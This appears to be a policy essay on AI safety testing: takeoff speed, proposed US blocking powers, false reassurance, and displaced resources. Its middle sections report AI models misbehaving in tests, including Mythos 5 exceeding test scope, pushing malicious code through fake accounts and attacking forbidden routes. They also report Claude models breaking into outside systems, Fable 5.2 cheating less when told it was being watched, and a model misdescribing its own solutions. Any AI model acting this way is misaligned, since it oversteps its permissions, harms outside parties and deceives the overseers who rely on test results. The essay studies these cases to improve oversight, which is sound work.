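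According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 opened to all users in the week of 12 June. The discovery therefore delayed general access by about nine weeks and changed what the public received. Anthropic's staff could still use the model, and in a fast takeoff the work inside the company may be the greater danger.

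The discovery also influenced the US government. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Mythos with the administration's new interest in reviewing models before release. Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary testing framework on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement, so a six-week takeoff starting at the announcement would have ended two weeks before the order.

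### Results that nobody has to act on

AISI can report that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to block the release. It has to persuade the developer, or persuade ministers, who would need legal powers to intervene.

Developers can block their own releases, and until 2026 Anthropic had categorically committed to pause if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook that links its tests to its safety measures. Under the new version, adopted on 24 February, Anthropic would pause only if it were leading the AI race and the catastrophic risk were material. Staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview the same day, but the shared date does not show that one led to the other.

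The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals continue. But if three companies adopted the same condition and none was clearly ahead, none would have to pause, however alarming their results.

Anthropic also made clear that the policy's requirements were not the reason it withheld Mythos Preview. The company's managers withheld the model because they judged that they should, and they might have judged differently if a rival had been about to launch a similar one.

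The US government showed in June that it can act within days, when it restricted Fable 5 in the week of the model's launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly. It published neither the order nor its reasons.

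In this case the government had the authority and the will to act, but apparently no agreed threshold or prepared response. That authority was also poorly suited to a fast takeoff, because an order that bars foreign nationals leaves a company's American researchers free to keep running the model.

### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested whether a country with a lot of public health capacity would use it well. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first edition in October 2019. The United States ranked first of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100. The pandemic arrived a few months later and killed more than a million Americans, giving the country one of the highest death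 rates in the rich world.

Researchers soon checked whether the scores had predicted how countries fared against COVID-19. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the scores had not predicted their responses (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*). A larger study of 177 countries, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

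Such comparisons can mislead because countries with high scores tend to count their deaths more completely and have older populations, whom COVID-19 was more likely to kill. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of excess deaths, including ones that governments had not reported, and adjusted them for age. It found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality. But the association disappeared with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths.

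The index's makers themselves objected that capacity helps only if leaders use it. They also noted that the index had never rated any country as fully prepared, and that the US had scored badly on public confidence in the government and on access to healthcare, where it ranked 175th.

Preparedness may well have saved lives on average, but the United States had the highest preparedness score in the world and still had a very poor outcome. The size of AISI's staff and the number of models it has tested are similarly weak evidence of what a British government would do with an alarming result.

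### Two proposals for blocking powers

Two American proposals would settle in advance who can stop a dangerous model. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The other is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October.

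Both proposals apply to an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. They give the Commerce Department the leading role and prevent other federal agencies from stopping a model on these grounds. They also require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) for the draft.

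They differ most in who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. If there was no time to warn the developer, the Secretary could skip the warning and explain why in writing. The order would:

- take effect as soon as the developer received it;
- cover development and internal use as well as release;
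- extend to later models trained substantially on the outputs of the suspended one;
- last up to 45 days, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. If both used all their time, the ruling would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until there was a final one.

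Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal district court judge in Washington (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). It would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). The court would decide "without deference" to either, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim mentions no deadline for the ruling.

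The table gives a rough estimate of how long each procedure would take. Only the 72-hour limits come from the proposals, and the other durations are guesses.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports an imminent risk | Up to 3 days | Up to 3 days |
| Commerce prepares its case | 1 day | 5 days |
| Decision | Same day, by the Secretary | 7–21 days, by a judge |
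| Total | About 4 days | About 15–29 days |

In a six-week takeoff, the FRONTIER Act would leave more than five weeks in which an order could matter, and a single provisional order could last until the takeoff was over. Anthropic's procedure would leave two to four weeks. In a four-day takeoff, the FRONTIER order would arrive as the takeoff ended, unless the evaluator called the Secretary at once. Anthropic's procedure would almost certainly be too slow, though it could move faster if the final text allowed emergency orders like those federal judges issue within a day in other kinds of cases.

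These estimates leave out the time it takes to notice the danger, which was 11 days in the July incident.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the June order had cut off its customers for more than two weeks. But Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed mandatory testing in June that would let governments block high-risk deployments. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws. Unlike Anthropic's draft, a better compromise would let the Secretary act first. It would also add the early review that the FRONTIER Act lacks, by requiring a judge to review the order within, say, ten days.

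Both proposals also let officials issue an order only once the risk is imminent. In a slow takeoff, a test might reveal a danger 300 days before any harm, when it would be hard to call the risk imminent. If officials had to wait until the last month to issue an order, they would lose 270 days of warning. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to submit to continuous assessment by licensed evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves.

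### Rules agreed in advance

Developers and governments can save time by agreeing on rules of the form "if a test shows X, do Y". People then argue about X and Y before the test, when they don't yet know whom the result will hurt. In the earlier example, the decision took 60 days and the harm happened on day 20, so the decision came 40 days after the harm. If a rule cut the decision to two days, there would be 18 days left to carry it out before the harm.

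The saving is real only if people can carry out the response a rule requires immediately. A company can restrict access to a model in an afternoon, but preparing new safeguards can take weeks, as it did for Astra. "Add adequate safeguards" is therefore a poor response to write into a rule meant for emergencies, unless the rule also restricts access to the model until the safeguards are ready.

#### Ways to choose the wrong X

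A developer's safety policy may not cover the danger that turns out to matter. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under its scaling policy, it judged the catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research to be low. It withheld the model because of the risk of hacking. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disputed the claim that the policy had "failed to gate this release" and suggested that Anthropic had limited the release because of specific threats, not because the model was too powerful in general. On either view, the policy would have let Anthropic release the model to everyone.

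A rule may also rely on a measure that stops reflecting how dangerous a model is. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing than that, the government will have no power under the bill to stop them. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so covering those models would take another act of Congress.

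Even when a threshold is well chosen, it may be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. In April, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. METR later estimated the pace of progress at the company, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. If a burdensome response had depended on the answer, its supporters and opponents could each have cited a reasonable estimate.

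Developers have moved away from such rules partly for these reasons. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes version 3.0 as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In an overall assessment, managers can account for dangers nobody foresaw, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. But it takes longer and is easier to bend under commercial pressure.

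A company can also weaken its own fixed rules if it decides what they mean. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own policy's deadline for explaining how the model changed its risk assessment. The dispute depends partly on when the model counted as deployed. A rule would leave less room for interpretation if outsiders could determine whether the event that triggers it had happened.

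#### Temporary holds

How much harm a wrong threshold does depends heavily on the response it triggers. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A permanent ban would stop the eight dangerous models but also eliminate nine useful products. A ten-day hold while testers check the result would delay those nine products by ten days each.

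A short automatic hold also makes caution the default. Normally a release goes ahead unless somebody with authority stops it and accepts the blame for the delay. With a hold, somebody has to decide to lift it and give reasons. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are also temporary, but the Secretary would have to decide to issue one.

In a slow takeoff, a ten-day hold would be long enough to repeat a test and begin a proper debate about what to do next. The same hold would outlast a four-day takeoff, so it could matter even if no official ever reached a decision. It would have to cover the company's internal work, because a hold on the release alone would still let the company use the model to help build its successors.

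## False reassurance

Officials who ignore an alarming test result may still act on a comforting one, by approving a release or letting a model work with less supervision. Testing does harm when the confidence it creates exposes more people and systems to a model, and that added exposure outweighs any reduction in risk from the testing. If that happened often, a government might be safer without evaluation capacity.

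### When passing a test does net harm

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones, and developers withhold every model it catches. Dangerous releases fall from 10% to 4% of all models. If the damage from a dangerous model is proportional to its use, testing does net harm only if passing the test multiplies that use by more than 2.5. If the test catches only 20%, dangerous releases fall to 8%, and the threshold is 1.25.

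| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous releases per 100 models | Chance that a released model is dangerous | Growth in use at which testing starts to do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8.2% | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 4 | 4.3% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1% | 10 times |

The last column is 1 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share caught. It doesn't depend on how many models are dangerous to begin with, so people who disagree about how risky AI is can still agree on how much extra use a test can justify.

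The test does no net harm if people know its catch rate and increase their use of released models only in proportion to the drop in risk. When the test catches 60% of dangerous models, the chance that a released model is dangerous falls from 10% to 4.3%, a factor of about 2.35. Even if people responded by using models 2.35 times as widely, total damage would be 6% lower than without the test.

Now suppose people wrongly believe that the test catches 95% of dangerous models, when it really catches 20%. They will put the chance that a passed model is dangerous at about 0.55%, which is 18 times lower than for an untested one. If they therefore use a passed model 18 times as widely, the damage will be more than 14 times what it would have been with no test. The danger comes from overestimating the catch rate, since a poor test does little harm if everyone knows it is poor.

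The model includes only damage, but wider use of harmless AI models also brings benefits. The effect of a passed test depends on what people would have done without the test. If a company would have released its AI model just as widely without one, passing exposes nobody new to it.

However, the calculation assumes that developers withhold every dangerous model the test catches. If they withhold only 30% of those models and release the rest as widely as untested ones, the break-even point for the 60% test falls from 2.5 to 1.45. Testing is therefore most likely to backfire where good results lead to wider release but bad results are ignored.

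### Why tests miss dangers

Tests miss some dangers because of weak elicitation. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would have a 70% chance of failing, and three attempts would have a 34% chance of all failing.

Testers also learn little about situations they don't create. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

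XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. The model mistook an unrelated developer's software project for a target, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

The instructions for some challenges mistakenly banned use of the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. AISI had not set out to test what the model does when it can't solve a challenge within the rules, and would have learned much less about this had the instructions been correct.

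AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but the tests will reveal less about how models behave when they can reach real systems.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic looks for it by having an investigator review each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice.

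*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

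A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

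One small experiment did measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran two models in a honeypot, an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, both with and without a sentence announcing that the environment measured agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the announcement | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
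| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The announcement barely affected Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate to 7%, about a fifth of the rate without it. A tester who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how readily the model cheats. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used one environment, which was an obvious trap even without the announcement, so neither figure shows how often Fable 5.2 cheats in ordinary use.

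With 1,000 runs instead of 100, a tester could measure the 7% very precisely and still be wrong about what the model does when it detects no monitoring.

In investigating the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than the other models they compared, and that newer models showed far less of this behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations predict good test scores but different behaviour outside the tests, so records of ordinary use would be better evidence than more tests of the same kind.

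### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, mainly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm if one of these claims is wrong. It lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may change suddenly as they grow.

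The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. During those months, people who relied on the earlier rating were trusting a safeguard that was partly missing.

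METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July had been low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

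They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The version they read contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company later promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

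#### Did the review reassure falsely?

An outside tester's agreement that a risk is low is weaker evidence if the tester would probably have agreed even if the risk were high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment like this one finds the risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The finding should lower the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 14%. Someone who treats "METR agrees" as settling the matter is falsely reassured, even if the risk is low.

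METR's review reduced false reassurance for anyone who read past the verdict. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for it. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes this as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Readers learned that they should put less trust in the company's monitoring and that the low risk depended on the models' limited abilities.

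In May, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the report, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

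METR's November review of the same kind of risk was similarly split, and people who remember only the verdicts will count three endorsements in six months.

Preparing for outside review also exposed a mistake. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

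The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in February, and METR (2026) reviewed that assessment in March, but neither knew about the break-in. It might not have changed their conclusions, but it was the kind of evidence they were looking for and was already in Anthropic's records.

The October review is therefore better evidence that testing corrects reassurance than that testing creates it. But the reassuring verdict reaches more people than the corrections in the details.

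### What behavioural tests can't establish

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that no test of a model's behaviour can verify that the model has no hidden objective. Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one.

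Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden objective. If those models always conceal it, they pass as often as the others, and a model that has passed any number of tests still has a 1% chance of having one. If a test exposes half of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. A test's value therefore depends on how often it exposes models with hidden objectives, which testers can't learn from the models that pass.

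The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

| Claim about a model | Are behavioural tests enough? |
|---|---|
| It has a particular ability | Yes |
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Yes |
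| It has no hidden objective | No |
| It does not deceive | No |

Seth and Sankarapu would therefore use behavioural tests only for narrow claims. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and discussed seven in detail. Under each of the seven, independent testers had too little access to verify everything the document called for. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it breaks many requirements down into specific tests. The survey is less solid than the central argument, since they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts.

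#### Would looking inside the model help?

The paper's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. It cites a study of linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In staged cases of concealment, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Even a 1% false positive rate causes trouble if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that checks 100,000 answers will catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones. Someone will have to check every alarm, and only about 9% will be real. Probes that work on staged deception may also miss kinds that nobody thought to stage.

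Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence could become a new source of false reassurance, and consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. To address it, they would require three kinds of evidence to agree. A probe has to detect the relevant pattern, disabling the parts of the model that seem responsible has to change its behaviour, and a comparison has to show that the pattern appeared during safety training. Independent testers would repeat each check and publish the result even if the check failed. The simpler checks are feasible today on small and medium-sized models, but the full set is not yet feasible on the largest.

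A common reply is that regulators accept statistical evidence of safety for aircraft and medical devices. The paper answers that these products fail in better-understood ways than AI systems do, under conditions limited by physics or chemistry. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being inspected.

The central argument holds for claims that something is absent, but it doesn't show that behavioural tests are useless against misalignment. An ordinary hacking test exposed some of Mythos 5's worst behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if, over two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

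### Why the danger may peak before a fast takeoff

METR judged the risk low mainly because AI abilities were limited, and that reason will stop applying as abilities grow. A low risk rating can be correct for a model with bad goals and modest abilities, but the same rating would be wrong for a successor with the same goals and far greater abilities.

Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. That is reasonable if each model closely resembles the last, but even then a clean record can't rule out a low rate of dangerous models. Thirty harmless models in a row would be enough to rule out, with about 95% confidence, that one model in ten is dangerous. But if one in twenty were dangerous, a run of thirty harmless ones would still happen about a fifth of the time. In a fast takeoff, the next model may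 also differ more from the previous thirty than they differed from one another.

Reviews also arrive late. METR's October review covered models from 15 July, but METR published it 14 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A fast takeoff could begin and end within such a delay.

In a fast takeoff, the most serious exposure may be inside the company. After several good results in a row, managers may let models run experiments with less review or give them access to more systems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems the August report disclosed. If a fast takeoff started under such conditions, managers would have only days or weeks to notice that their trust in the models was no longer justified. The worked example therefore put the loss from false reassurance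 three times higher in a fast takeoff.

A company that fears losing to a rival may give its models more freedom whatever the test results, and in that case a good result adds no risk. False reassurance does the most damage at a cautious company, where managers would have kept the restrictions if the model had not passed.

One remedy is to make every result expire. A pass could apply only to the model tested and lapse once a successor exceeds it by a set margin. The company would then have to supervise the successor as if nobody had tested any of its models. This would be a nuisance in ordinary times, when most successors are only slightly better. In a fast takeoff, it would remove permissions that the company had granted based on much weaker models.

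### Do people misread test results?

The evidence that people misread AI test results is thin. The longest record of a similar problem comes from financial auditing, where scholars have written since at least the 1970s about an "expectation gap" between what auditors can verify and what readers of company accounts expect of them. Seth and Sankarapu draw the comparison with AI, but the auditing record can't show how large the gap is for AI.

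When Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the environments in a new benchmark, peralice thought Anthropic might have solved straightforward cheating. Some runs that the grading software had marked as cheating looked so honest that peralice suspected the software was wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. peralice is a specialist and had access to the full transcripts, while most officials will see only a summary.

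Summaries can also be more comforting than the evidence. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both wordings are accurate, but a reader of the public one could easily assume the figure was well below two.

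Anthropic sent Congress a similar message in a letter after the break-ins. It wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

None of these cases shows that anyone used a model more widely as a result, and the objection depends on that. An institute could test this fairly cheaply by telling half of a group of officials that a model "passed", giving the other half the same result with its uncertainty, and asking both how widely they would allow the model to be used. If the first group allowed much wider use, the institute could estimate how much its wording adds to the risk.

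### Lower bounds, published limits and refusing to certify

Defenders of testing can reply that the problem lies in how people report results, and that testers can fix it.

Evaluators could treat every result as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI reasoned this way when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. The approach works well for showing that a model has an ability, since a model that has broken into a network can do so. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most it might do, so a lower bound needs a safety margin, such as assuming that the model can handle tasks twice as long as those it completed. The false reassurance returns if the margin is too small, while an overly large margin makes developers delay harmless models for no reason.

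Lower bounds are less reliable for behaviour. A model may cheat less in a test than in ordinary work because it suspects it is being tested, or more because the tester has tempted it. Either figure for Fable 5.2, 7% or 34%, could be too low or too high.

Testers could also publish the limits of each test. If a model does nothing forbidden in 43 runs, the tester can report that the true violation rate is probably below 7%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. That is much more informative than "no violations found", though it holds only for the situations tested and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

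An evaluation's limits are harder to publish when the evidence is secret. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study of accelerating research, saying it was removing information that could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much was missing.

Many people will never reach such a table. The August risk report had a section on its limitations, but the report was 186 pages long and its rating was a single word. Limitations are most useful in the same sentence as the result, because anyone who quotes the result without them then has to remove them deliberately.

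The strictest reply is that testers should never certify a model as safe. They would report what they tried and what happened, and leave the judgement to others. Developers would then have no official approval to cite, but people could still infer it. If the government tests a model and then allows its release, most people will assume it passed, whatever the testers wrote.

Refusing to certify anything would also sacrifice useful reassurance. A hospital choosing software has good reason to want confirmation that a model's error rate stays within a stated limit, and tests can provide it. Testers would do better to follow the position paper's distinction, certifying narrow claims that their evidence supports and refusing to certify that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to make the same distinction, so that nobody can satisfy a requirement about hidden objectives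 with a behavioural test.

All of these measures limit how much people relax after a good result, but they don't help tests catch dangerous models more often. An institute with weak tests can tolerate far less carelessness among its readers than one with strong tests. New institutes usually have the weakest tests and the most need to prove they are useful, so they have to be the most careful about what they claim.

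## Money, staff and attention taken from other work

Even a test that nobody misreads uses money, specialists and political attention that could have gone to other work. The earlier worked example left out the value of the best alternative use of those resources. In that example, building an institute was worth 23.8 on average, given a 60% chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose its specialists would otherwise have done research that helps only if takeoff is fast. Building the institute stops being worthwhile once that research would be worth about 40 in a fast takeoff, because 0.6 × 40 is about 24. A government certain of a fast takeoff would then lose 57 by building the institute, instead of 17.

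### What testing displaces

New public money for evaluation takes very little from other safety work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million. Without AISI, the government would probably have spent most of this on things unrelated to AI, and hardly any on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AISI has also attracted money to alignment. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million, including contributions from partners, and was funding 60 projects. The objection is stronger for a charitable foundation with a fixed AI safety budget, because every grant to a tester leaves less for other researchers.

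Skilled people are harder to replace. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies. How much good this does depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose 30 of an institute's 100 testers would have done alignment or security research, and the other 70 would have done nothing relevant to AI risk. The institute is a net gain if the average tester does more than 30% as much good as the average researcher. If 90 of the 100 would have been researchers, the threshold rises to 90%. Testers might well reach 90% in a slow takeoff. If takeoff is too fast for warnings, 30% is plausible but 90% is doubtful.

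An institute can weaken the objection that it takes staff from other work by recruiting and training ordinary software engineers and security specialists. It will still need a few leaders who understand frontier models, and these are also the people alignment teams most want to hire.

Political attention is also limited. Legislatures pass few laws on AI, and a bill to fund a testing centre may use up the time and goodwill that a bill on biological defences needed. But one centre can serve several causes. IFP's response to the employees' letter made 23 recommendations, and seven name the US centre, including those on verification technology, cyber defence and the security of model weights. Legislators who fund the centre could help all seven at once, although its managers would have to divide the same specialists among them.

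### How the field divides its money and staff

There are few good figures on how AI safety money and staff are divided between evaluation and other work, because budgets usually describe whole organisations and most organisations do several kinds of work. AISI's £360 million covers alignment and control research as well as tests, so it overstates what Britain spends on evaluation. The Alignment Project's £27 million doesn't show how AISI divides its own budget either, because some of that money came from partners.

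Staff are no easier to classify. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three main areas of work: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. The monitoring team was developing ways to measure how well automated systems catch misbehaving AI. METR also planned to start work in 2026 on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. Counting all of METR's staff as evaluators would therefore include people whose work is close to alignment research.

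The Star reports that worldwide investment in AI safety is tiny compared with spending on building and selling AI. If so, safety organisations could recruit far more people from AI development than from one another.

Institutes could improve the figures with little effort by publishing how many weeks of staff time they spend on each kind of work and what jobs their recruits held before. Previous jobs are an imperfect guide to what recruits would otherwise have done, but they would at least show whether an institute was mainly hiring alignment researchers.

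### The alternatives in a fast takeoff

A government that expects a fast takeoff has at least four other ways to use its money and specialists.

| Alternative | What it could do in a fast takeoff | How much it depends on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make the systems less likely to pursue bad goals | Heavily, because researchers need to know whether their methods work |
| Security of model weights | Stop thieves from copying the systems | Little, beyond identifying which models most need protection |
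| Defences against cyber and biological attack | Limit the damage if someone misuses a model | Little for general defences, heavily for safeguards built into models |
| Technology for verifying agreements | Let rivals check that others have slowed down | Little for limits on computing, heavily for limits on what models can do |

Of the work that competes with evaluation for resources, alignment research overlaps with it the most. After some of AISI's own tests went wrong in July 2026, AISI (2026) studied how alignment failures had contributed, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. Both relied on evidence from the tests. An alignment team without evaluators would have to build its own tests, so moving every tester into alignment research would add less research capacity than the number of people moved.

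Alignment research may also lose some of its value in a fast takeoff. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to help train and monitor stronger ones and to protect critical systems from them. This works less well if abilities rise quickly, because the gap between the trusted models and the new ones widens. A fair comparison of evaluation with alignment research would count the value that each loses in a fast takeoff.

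Weight security is a stronger alternative use of the same money and staff because it works even when nobody has time to interpret an evaluation result. Strict limits on who can copy a model's weights protect against theft whether or not anyone has tested the model. A company that doesn't know which of its models is the most dangerous can protect the newest ones. But these limits don't make the company's own use of a model safer.

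Many defences have the same advantage. Patched software, for example, resists intruders however they learned to break in. IFP worries that in some fields, such as biology, AI may give attackers new abilities before anyone can develop a defence. If so, a defence that takes years to build has to be ready before a fast takeoff starts.

Defences built into models are different, because somebody has to check that they work. In October 2026 AISI reported on one for open-weight protein models, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data. It was effective and removed little else, but it might not survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model. Without the test, a government might have relied on this defence too heavily.

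IFP estimated that barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology, whereas AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff. Moving five of them would enlarge the verification field by about 10% and shrink AISI's technical staff by less than 5%. Few testers could move, though, because much of the verification work concerns computer hardware.

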